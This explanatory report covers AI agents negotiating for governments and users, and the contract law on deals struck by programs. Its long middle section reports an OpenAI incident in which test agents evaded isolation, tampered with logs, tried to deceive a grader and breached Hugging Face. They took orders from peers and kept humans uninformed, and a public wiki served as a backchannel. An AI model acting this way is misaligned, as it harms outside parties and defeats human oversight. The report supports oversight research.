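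An agent that never yields gives an advantage only if the other side knows about it and believes that it can't yield. If the commitment is secret and the opponent stands firm one time in ten, the agent wins 1 point in nine encounters out of ten and loses 10 points in the other. That is an average loss of 0.1 points, the same as before.

Credible disclosure can therefore prevent the disaster, provided it comes while the other government can still choose what to do. But it also rewards whichever government commits first, so both have a reason to hurry. If a government can disclose one agent and use another, the other government has little reason to believe the disclosure.

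Disclosure by both sides can work better. Suppose each agent can read the other's instructions before acting, and both are told to yield if the two sets of instructions are identical and to stand firm otherwise. Both then yield and get 0. A government that switched to an agent that always stands firm would get −10, so it has no reason to switch. But an agent might misread the other's instructions and cause the disaster by mistake.

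Hammond and colleagues list mistaken commitments among the risks of advanced agents. They suggest remedies that include mutual transparency, limits on agents' power to make commitments and keeping humans involved. A person who can still back down makes disaster less likely but also a threat less convincing. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. A government that wants to win a confrontation may therefore be reluctant to keep a person in charge.

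Payne's models couldn't bind themselves, so his tournament didn't test this problem directly. But if two governments use agents that never make concessions in practice, the result could be similar. In the game between two copies of Claude, nuclear use began on turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. This is only one game per model, but it suggests the choice of agent could matter a great deal.

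### Drafting and checking treaties

Agents could also help governments reach agreements. A treaty with ten disputed clauses and four possible wordings for each has just over a million possible versions (4¹⁰). Diplomats can seriously discuss only a few of them, while an agent could check far more against its government's priorities.

Agents could also look for trades between issues. Suppose a treaty covers inspections and missile numbers. One country values getting its way on inspections at 10 points and on missile numbers at 4, and the other country's values are the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 7 points. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, both get 10. The *PieArena* experiments offer some support for this, since two copies of GPT-5 found more joint value in a job negotiation than pairs of MBA students did. But a government might hide its real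 priorities to get a better deal, just as buyers and sellers do.

After a treaty is signed, agents could compare declared missile numbers with satellite images and inspection reports, and alert inspectors to discrepancies. Better verification would ease the commitment problem, because each country would depend less on the other's word. The agents would also have to avoid false alarms, which could damage trust in a treaty that both sides were keeping.

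The crisis simulations provide little evidence about these uses. In Payne's game, the closest option to a negotiated settlement was proposing a ceasefire, and no model did so. Jensen and colleagues asked about arms control, but the models could only cooperate or refuse. Gemini refused 69% of the time, while GPT-5.2 cooperated 56% of the time. The researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions, which is what diplomats would normally discuss. Some of the refusals may therefore be due to the limited choice of answers.

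### Advice and the authority to agree

Rivera and colleagues distinguish between agents that advise officials and agents that can act on their own. Most known government use is advisory. Elbaum and Panter wrote in July 2025 that the US government was already using language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

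Diplomats are still working out how AI will affect their profession. The AI Negotiation Forum, which brings together practitioners and researchers, ran a global survey in October and November 2026 on how AI is changing negotiation, mediation and diplomacy, including how it affects human judgement and how teams make decisions.

An AI agent that only advises can draft treaty texts without committing its government, but one with authority to agree could turn a misunderstanding into a promise that other countries rely on. A sensible division of work would let agents search for possible deals and exchange non-binding drafts, while officials decide what to offer and what to accept.

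That division works only if officials really make the decisions. Rivera and colleagues warn that people facing too much information may come to follow an agent's advice with little thought, which would leave the agent effectively in charge. One easy precaution is to ask the model the same question several times and show officials all the answers. On 42% of the escalation prompts in Jensen and colleagues' study, DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked only once would not have known that the advice could change.

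## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: 1,200 agents coordinating unseen

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test found a way to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

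*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. OpenAI let the three researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

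### The first request for help

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that some probably have no solution.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual safeguards.

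On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that they all used, so it left a short note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. The first agent seems not to have realized that it had started the exchange, because its reasoning describes many agents discovering messaging at the same time.

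Over the next few days, agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and altered some records of their own actions. The unsolved tasks seem to have driven much of this, since 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198.

### A coordinator and its assignments

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same impossible task found the board. This agent had a much larger budget, so the first agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The second agent decided to delegate the work instead of doing everything itself.

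The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. It had no formal authority over any of them. OpenAI had trained its models to delegate and accept work through an official tool, and the company thinks this habit carried over to the improvised board.

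The agents also invented conventions as they needed them. By the second day, the board had so many entries that replies were hard to find. One agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent wrote to it. Five hours later, another agent created a mailbox, apparently independently, and others used this one. Some hours after that, a third agent inspected a mailbox that was seven minutes old and copied the arrangement.

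### HOLD, VETO and a 40-second wait

Agents working on the same files could ruin one another's work, so they developed rules for taking turns. They used HOLD to tell others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal. A shared file could have an owner, the only agent allowed to change it.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a file needed by a whole team disappeared while its owner was silent. Another member had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule about owners. It looked up what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked that member.

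In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited only about 40 seconds, got no answer, and proceeded. The agent had technically followed the rule, but it hadn't given the others a realistic chance to object. Other agents ignored requests to wait. One agent complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, so the next job would run the wrong program.

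Nothing on the board proved who had written a message. On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, a basic form of the identity checks that companies are now developing for their own agents. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

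### Agents that gave up their own task

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Recruiters could be insistent. One agent had promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another told it to "please honor commit" and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that it didn't want to throw away its remaining budget but fairness required it to continue. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm whether it went through with the experiment. A different agent agreed to sacrifice its run when others urged it to, although it still had a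 very large budget.

OpenAI had given each agent its own task to see how well that agent could do it. An agent that abandoned its task to help the group was therefore failing its principal, even if its reasoning sounded generous. Wijk and colleagues found many cases of agents helping others with no clear benefit to their own task, and noticed none that tried to take help without contributing.

### The false belief behind the joint effort

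Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found each answer. The agents spent days trying to get past this check by deception, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it. OpenAI says this work didn't improve their scores.

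Agents on the board corrected some other mistakes quickly. When one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next wave of computer restarts, others soon pointed out the error. The belief about grading was much harder to test because OpenAI's system shut an agent down once it had submitted its answer, so no agent could return to tell the others that its answer had passed.

The agents were also poorly placed to question one another's reading of the paper, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and were likely to draw the same conclusion. Copies of one trading agent can similarly all sell on the same news.

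The false belief also made agents easier to recruit. Recruiters could argue that an agent that had already seen its answer had nothing left to lose, because the agent thought the grader would disqualify it, even though it could still have passed.

### How the group turned on Hugging Face

Agents turned to Hugging Face to look for information about the grader. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board, more than 90% took part, at least briefly.

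An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the grader or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping others as a reason. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no right to authorise anything. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

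A few agents refused to join, and others objected only to particular tactics. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person. The first agent followed the group's rules and did not send the email. Meanwhile, hundreds of agents were on their way to breaking into the company that hosted such datasets.

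Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

Staff had noticed similar behaviour before July. Since May, agents had been leaving one another messages during training, and several warning signs reached people who could have acted on them.

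| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to agents with administrator access to an internal service | They repaired and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
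| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

People need three things to oversee agents: access to the record, an understanding of it and enough time to act. OpenAI clearly had access, and its responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but they treated what they found mainly as a security problem in one piece of software. Erasing the board on 6 July did not change the agents' tendency to look for one another, and a new board appeared two days later.

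OpenAI already used automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Even so, agents posting at the average rate of the first three hours would post about 200 messages in those 30 minutes.

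### Why no agent told a human

Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six cases, and none of those agents did so.

One agent considered whether to report exposed passwords and decided that this wasn't its task. Others noted that they had no user to tell, but didn't look for another way to report the problem. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. A clear reporting channel might have helped the agents that saw no way to reach a person, but it would have helped less with the many that never considered reporting.

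There was little evidence that the agents were hiding from people. They tried to evade automated checks and reasoned at length about deceiving the grader, but rarely reasoned about human reviewers. This makes the oversight failure more striking, because staff could have learned a great deal by reading what the agents wrote.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators could not read it all, however. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and more than 30 working years for all of them. The message board also had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

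The messages were also hard to understand out of context because they were strings of abbreviations, names and technical terms joined by underscores. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. The agents often understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of similar models working on similar tasks.

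The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description, the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

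The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they can't rule out that it misled them, and they aren't confident they would have noticed. They think a careful person with enough time would have made far fewer errors, but they couldn't have done anything similar in six days without AI readers.

Early conclusions could also easily have been wrong because the roughly 285 transcripts available during the first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's estimate. A larger set followed, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators only then discovered that agents had successfully altered some records, which they found in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small experiments, but more skilful tampering would have been harder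 to detect.

### The limits of the inquiry

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance. The investigators looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so they didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also didn't assess the company's safeguards or its response. They couldn't run the research model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes a removal.

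The investigators received no payment apart from the computing credits. But METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the researcher David Krueger, who thinks dozens of properly independent people should have had as much time and access as they needed.

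The criticism of the scope seems fair. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did in one week, especially where the investigators could trace messages to their writers, but much weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is. It also does not establish how much the coordination helped, since the agents never achieved their main aim, a general way past the imagined grader.

### 18,000 posts on a German wiki

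A second case, in which anyone could have read the messages, came to light in September 2026. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The four found posts by agents on DseWiki, a largely inactive German website for programmers.

The researchers counted about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). They think the agents needed to look things up online for a task, and were supposed to read websites but not write on them. The agents used the wiki mainly to exchange answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carried 3,700 different names over six weeks. The number of agents may differ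 from the number of names, because an agent could presumably use more than one.

The wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June. One agent then directed the others to a backup page, according to Nolan. Von Arx and Byrd told Reuters that they came across the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. OpenAI confirmed the activity only after Reuters published the story, and said it was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents appear to have gathered.

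The moderators could see the posts but had no control over the agents. OpenAI could stop the agents, but it apparently took weeks to notice the posts or act on them. The researchers infer that OpenAI staff eventually intervened, because the posts ended abruptly after visitors connected with the company looked at the site.

### When written reasoning is not enough

OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor more of its models' written reasoning. This would probably have worked in July, but it may become less reliable. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the reasoning of its newer Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling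 what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

One alternative is to examine what happens inside the model, and researchers at the University of Oxford have worked on detecting collusion between agents this way. While producing text, a model computes large sets of numbers called activations. A small program called a probe can learn from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany deception or collusion. Comparing the probe's results across several agents might then expose a group whose messages look harmless individually.

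A probe has to learn from known cases, which are often staged, and it may not recognise a new kind of cooperation. A probe that wrongly flagged 1% of well-behaved agents would produce 300 false alarms in a test with 30,000 of them, and staff would have to investigate each one. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which OpenAI has for its own models but a shop does not have for a stranger's agent.

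### One developer and no rival principals

Cooperation was easier here than in a negotiation because the agents came from one developer, ran on nearly identical models and had no rival principals. They also usually lost little by sharing a discovery, and Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit exchanges of favours. A buyer's agent seeks a low price and a seller's agent a high one, so they have much less reason to help each other. Agents for competing sellers are closer to this case, because all the sellers can gain from high prices.

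The agents' willingness to take orders from one another could also be a risk in negotiation. OpenAI concludes that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A purchasing agent that accepted a stranger's "GO" as permission could commit its principal to a deal that nobody had approved. The risk may be greater when both sides use the same company's model, since the agents may reason alike and easily understand each other's messages, but the incident didn't test this.

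Agents in commercial use would normally have more safeguards. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. But OpenAI had the complete message board and nearly all the transcripts. If the 1,200 agents had worked for 1,200 different companies, the investigators would have had to ask each company for its records.

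## Quoine v B2C2: who is bound when two programs make a contract

When agents for separate parties make a bad deal, someone has to bear the loss, even if no person saw it happen. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that two programs had made at an absurd price. The court knew of no earlier case in which someone had asked a judge to undo an algorithmic trade because of one side's mistake. The programs were simple compared with today's agents, but the judges still disagreed about whose knowledge should count.

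### Ten bitcoin for a coin worth 0.04

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and traded on it using a program that took prices from other exchanges and placed offers to buy and sell. This program did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, keeping enough offers open for customers to trade. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so the program lost access to outside prices and stopped offering to trade bitcoin and ether for each other. The alert that should have reported the fault was off.

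Over the next six days, the remaining offers ran out. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its program normally based prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange. To keep the program running when there were too few offers, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The two customers didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative.

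Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine hadn't given customers enough notice for the statement to become part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid.

### A contract that nobody knew about

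The court held that the programs had made valid contracts, although neither side knew of them until afterwards. It compared the contracts to a sale by a ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by leaving it ready to take money, without knowing who will buy. An English court in 2007 similarly held insurers to policies that software had issued under their criteria. B2C2 and the two customers had chosen to trade through programs and were content with the results, at least within the programmed limits.

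The dissenting judge didn't dispute that contracts had come into existence. He disagreed about whether a court could undo them.

### Why Boonen's knowledge mattered

Under Singapore law, there is no contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew about the mistake. If the other side only should have known, a court can cancel the contract only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew or should have known, but no person was watching when these trades happened around midnight.

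The four judges in the majority looked at what Boonen knew, because B2C2's program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so Boonen had settled the program's responses when he wrote it. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, since otherwise a trader could discover a fault and profit by leaving the program running.

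Boonen had first chosen a much higher fallback price, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. The trial judge found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had thought a sale at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in detail what might cause one. The appeal judges accepted these findings. They also held that the customers had mistakenly assumed the exchange would work properly, which wasn't a mistake about a term of the contract.

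Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that a programmer could not judge a trade in advance without knowing the circumstances. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. The answer was easy here, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed the trades to be cancelled, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or an innocent third party.

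The majority's approach gives traders more certainty. B2C2's program had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and such resales become risky if a court can later cancel the first deal. But Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, as it would have prevented B2C2 from making a huge profit from a forgotten update. His approach would be harder to apply to a price only twice the market rate.

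### A chair for 7,000 dollars

In the earlier chair sale, the woman would accept 30 dollars and the man would pay up to 70. Suppose both use agents built on language models. Her agent mistakes the chair for a valuable antique and asks for 7,000 dollars, and his agent accepts and pays.

Under the majority's approach, there is a contract, and the man has to show that someone on the woman's side knew of a mistake or should have known. It isn't clear who counts as the programmer. The model's developer has never heard of the chair. The company that built the shopping app wrote general instructions, and the woman gave her agent a minimum price. None of them chose 7,000 dollars or considered who might accept it.

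Anyone could trace B2C2's price to a number that Boonen had typed. A language model's reply is harder to trace because it depends on the model's training and the whole conversation, and the same prompt may produce a different reply. If a court looks only for a programmer who foresaw the mistake, it will usually find nobody, so even an absurd deal will stand. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop for AI that might have "a mind of its own".

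The majority's test would still cover deliberate exploitation, for example if the woman had told her agent to find confused buyers and close quickly at the highest possible price. But it gives her a reason not to watch her agent. Her knowledge would count against her if she noticed the 7,000-dollar offer before the man's agent accepted it and let the sale continue, but if she was asleep, she would have no knowledge to count. Courts can treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but people normally leave agents to work alone.

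Mance's approach would probably let the man cancel, because any reasonable seller would realise that something had gone wrong. The approach wouldn't help him if his agent had paid 95 dollars, which is 25 dollars over his limit, because the seller doesn't know his limit and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Suppose instead that the man's agent discloses that his limit is 70 dollars, and the agents settle on 69 rather than the original 52. He is 17 dollars worse off, but the contract would stand under both approaches because nobody is mistaken about the price and 69 dollars isn't suspicious. He would have a better case if her agent had obtained the limit by sending a fake notice from the system's operator. Her intention to deceive would be clear if she had written that trick into the prompt, but if the model had invented it, the court would again have to decide whose state of mind counts.

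### The American and United Nations rules

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, already covers contracts between programs. Every American state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the state's version of the main rule, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

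UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted the commission's earlier texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The table compares the American statute with the model law and its official guide, published by UNCITRAL (2025).

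| Question | American statute | UNCITRAL Model Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can two programs make a contract? | Yes | Yes, a lack of human review doesn't by itself invalidate it |
| Who is responsible for the program's act? | Generally the person using it, since the program is a tool | The person using it for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another procedure |
| What if the output was unexpected? | No special rule for a program's own errors | It still counts as the user's act, but an optional rule may stop the other side from relying on it |
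| When does a mistake undo the contract? | Special rules for some errors, otherwise ordinary contract law | Mostly left to national law |

The American statute protects people from their own errors more than from their agents' errors. Suppose the man buys from the woman's agent himself and types 700 dollars instead of 70. If he had no chance to correct the error, he can cancel the purchase, provided he reports the error promptly, returns the chair as instructed and hasn't benefited from it. If his agent makes the same error, the rule doesn't apply, because it covers only individuals' errors.

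UNCITRAL's optional rule, Article 8, is closer to Mance's approach. The other side can't rely on a program's act if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Under this rule, the man could probably escape the 7,000-dollar sale, and no one would need to identify a programmer. He would still have to accept the 95-dollar sale, because the woman couldn't have known his limit. He would probably also lose over the disclosed limit. The guide describes an unexpected act as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms, and a difference of 17 dollars probably wouldn't have done that.

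Article 8 could become less useful as people learn more about agents' mistakes, because users will find it harder to call those mistakes unexpected. Zhu and colleagues have already found, in shopping experiments, that agents exceeded budgets and revealed them to sellers.

The drafters also considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it. They left the question to judges, so the model law doesn't settle the disagreement in Quoine.

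### Court decisions and proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent American decisions and laws also tend to hold people and companies responsible for their agents. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that in a 2026 ruling involving the AI company Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the person who directs an agent to a password-protected website responsible for the access. The ruling narrowed the reach of a federal anti-hacking law, as PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* (2026) explains, so it doesn't decide who pays for a bad purchase.

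In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement discount. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses bear the cost of such errors. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, prevents companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused harm autonomously.

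An agent can also break the law to its user's advantage. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that agrees on a maximum price with other buyers' agents, which could breach competition law. Under UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse a party from complying with the law.

The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for companies, which the institute hasn't yet approved. Such terms could prevent many disputes. Quoine might have avoided its case if it had properly included its cancellation rule in its contract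 with customers.

### Who should bear the loss

Suppose one purchase in 10,000 goes wrong and loses 500 dollars, an average of 5 cents per purchase. A price check that costs 1 cent per purchase and prevents most of these losses is worth having, but the rule on who pays for the losses affects whether anyone installs it.

Making users pay encourages them to set clear limits and choose agents carefully. But consumers can't install a check in another company's software. They may also struggle to recognise a better agent, as Project Deal suggested.

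The deployer, the company that offers the agent or uses it in its own business, can install price checks, require approval for unusual purchases and buy insurance. But if it has to pay for every mistake, it may restrict the agent to trivial tasks. Ordinary software can easily enforce a limit of 70 dollars, so it seems right that the company behind the man's shopping app should pay if his agent spends 95. The case for making it pay is much weaker if the agent negotiates badly but stays within his limit.

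The model's developer is in the best position to fix a fault that affects thousands of agents. But it doesn't control each user's instructions, and users would have less reason to write them carefully if the developer paid for every bad bargain. Under negligence law, a developer generally pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether that rule is adequate when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of harm to third parties. If a careful developer's agent still fails once in 10,000 purchases, the victim may bear the loss. Making developers pay regardless of fault would protect victims, but developers would probably pass the cost on to all users.

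A platform can see both sides of a trade and block it beforehand if the price is absurd. Quoine could have prevented the dispute with a working alert, so making it pay gives it a reason to maintain one. If platforms can freely reverse trades, they may favour customers who complain, and one of the two customers had strongly urged Quoine to cancel. A fixed rule, such as cancelling within an hour any trade at more than ten times the recent price, would leave less room for favouritism.

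### Is there really no legal framework?

Anthropic wrote in its Project Deal report that legal and policy frameworks for AI models that trade for people "simply don't exist yet". *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article for the legal technology industry, repeated the claim and asked what legal status the agents' agreements had.

The law largely settles who is bound when two programs make a contract. Most American states have legally recognised such contracts for more than two decades. In an ordinary market, the man whose agent bought him a second identical snowboard would probably have to pay for it, because the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. The Singapore judges also thought courts could adapt existing contract law, though they accepted that legislation might eventually be more appropriate.

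Anthropic's claim is more accurate about who pays when a deal goes wrong. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that existing American law can't hold the agent itself responsible. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls the question of who must pay for harm to consumers "wide open". UNCITRAL's model law doesn't affect users' claims against their agents' providers, so whether a user can recover losses may depend on the provider's terms and on national law.

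There are also few public rules specifically for agents' payments. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported in August that a 40-member industry body governed the payment standard and that the US government had issued no rules of its own. Even where the law is clear, a court needs evidence of whose agent made the deal and what its user had authorised.

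## Identity, signed authority and records for agents of different organisations

Companies and standards bodies are building ways to record whose agent made a deal and what its user had authorised. How well these methods work depends on whether anyone has authority over both agents. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, organised their August 2026 report around that question, distinguishing systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, where no authority covers both sides. A company can move from one setting to another without noticing, for instance when a customer sends an agent to a booking service built for people.

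### One hotel booking in three settings

Suppose an employee needs a hotel for two nights near a conference, and her company will pay up to $600. Where one organisation governs everything, she asks the company's assistant, which passes the request to the company's booking agent. That agent reserves a room on a hotel's ordinary website. Where organisations share rules, the booking agent negotiates with the hotel's agent on a travel platform that both firms have joined. On the open internet, the booking agent searches a public directory and finds an agent that claims to represent a hotel, and the two agree on a room directly.

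| | One organisation | Shared rules | Open internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can see the messages? | The company sees everything its agents write | Both firms and the platform see the negotiation, but each firm sees only its own agent's reasoning | Both sides see the negotiation, but each sees only its own agent's reasoning |
| Who can stop the deal? | The company, until its agent confirms the booking | Either firm until its agent commits, and the platform during any cooling-off period | Each side can stop only its own agent, though a bank may block the payment |
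| Who can investigate later? | The company, from its own logs | The platform and both firms, if they can join their records | Each side has half the record, and a court can order the rest only if it can find the other owner |

Even two agents of the same company can misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks an AI assistant for a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with fixed fields would have prevented this, because the booking agent would have seen that the departure airport was blank and asked for it. One company can require all its agents to use such a form.

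Two companies can use the same form and still mean different things by it. The hotel's agent might enter the price before tax as the total, while the company's agent reads it as the full bill. A platform can define the terms for everybody and make both agents restate the deal before they commit.

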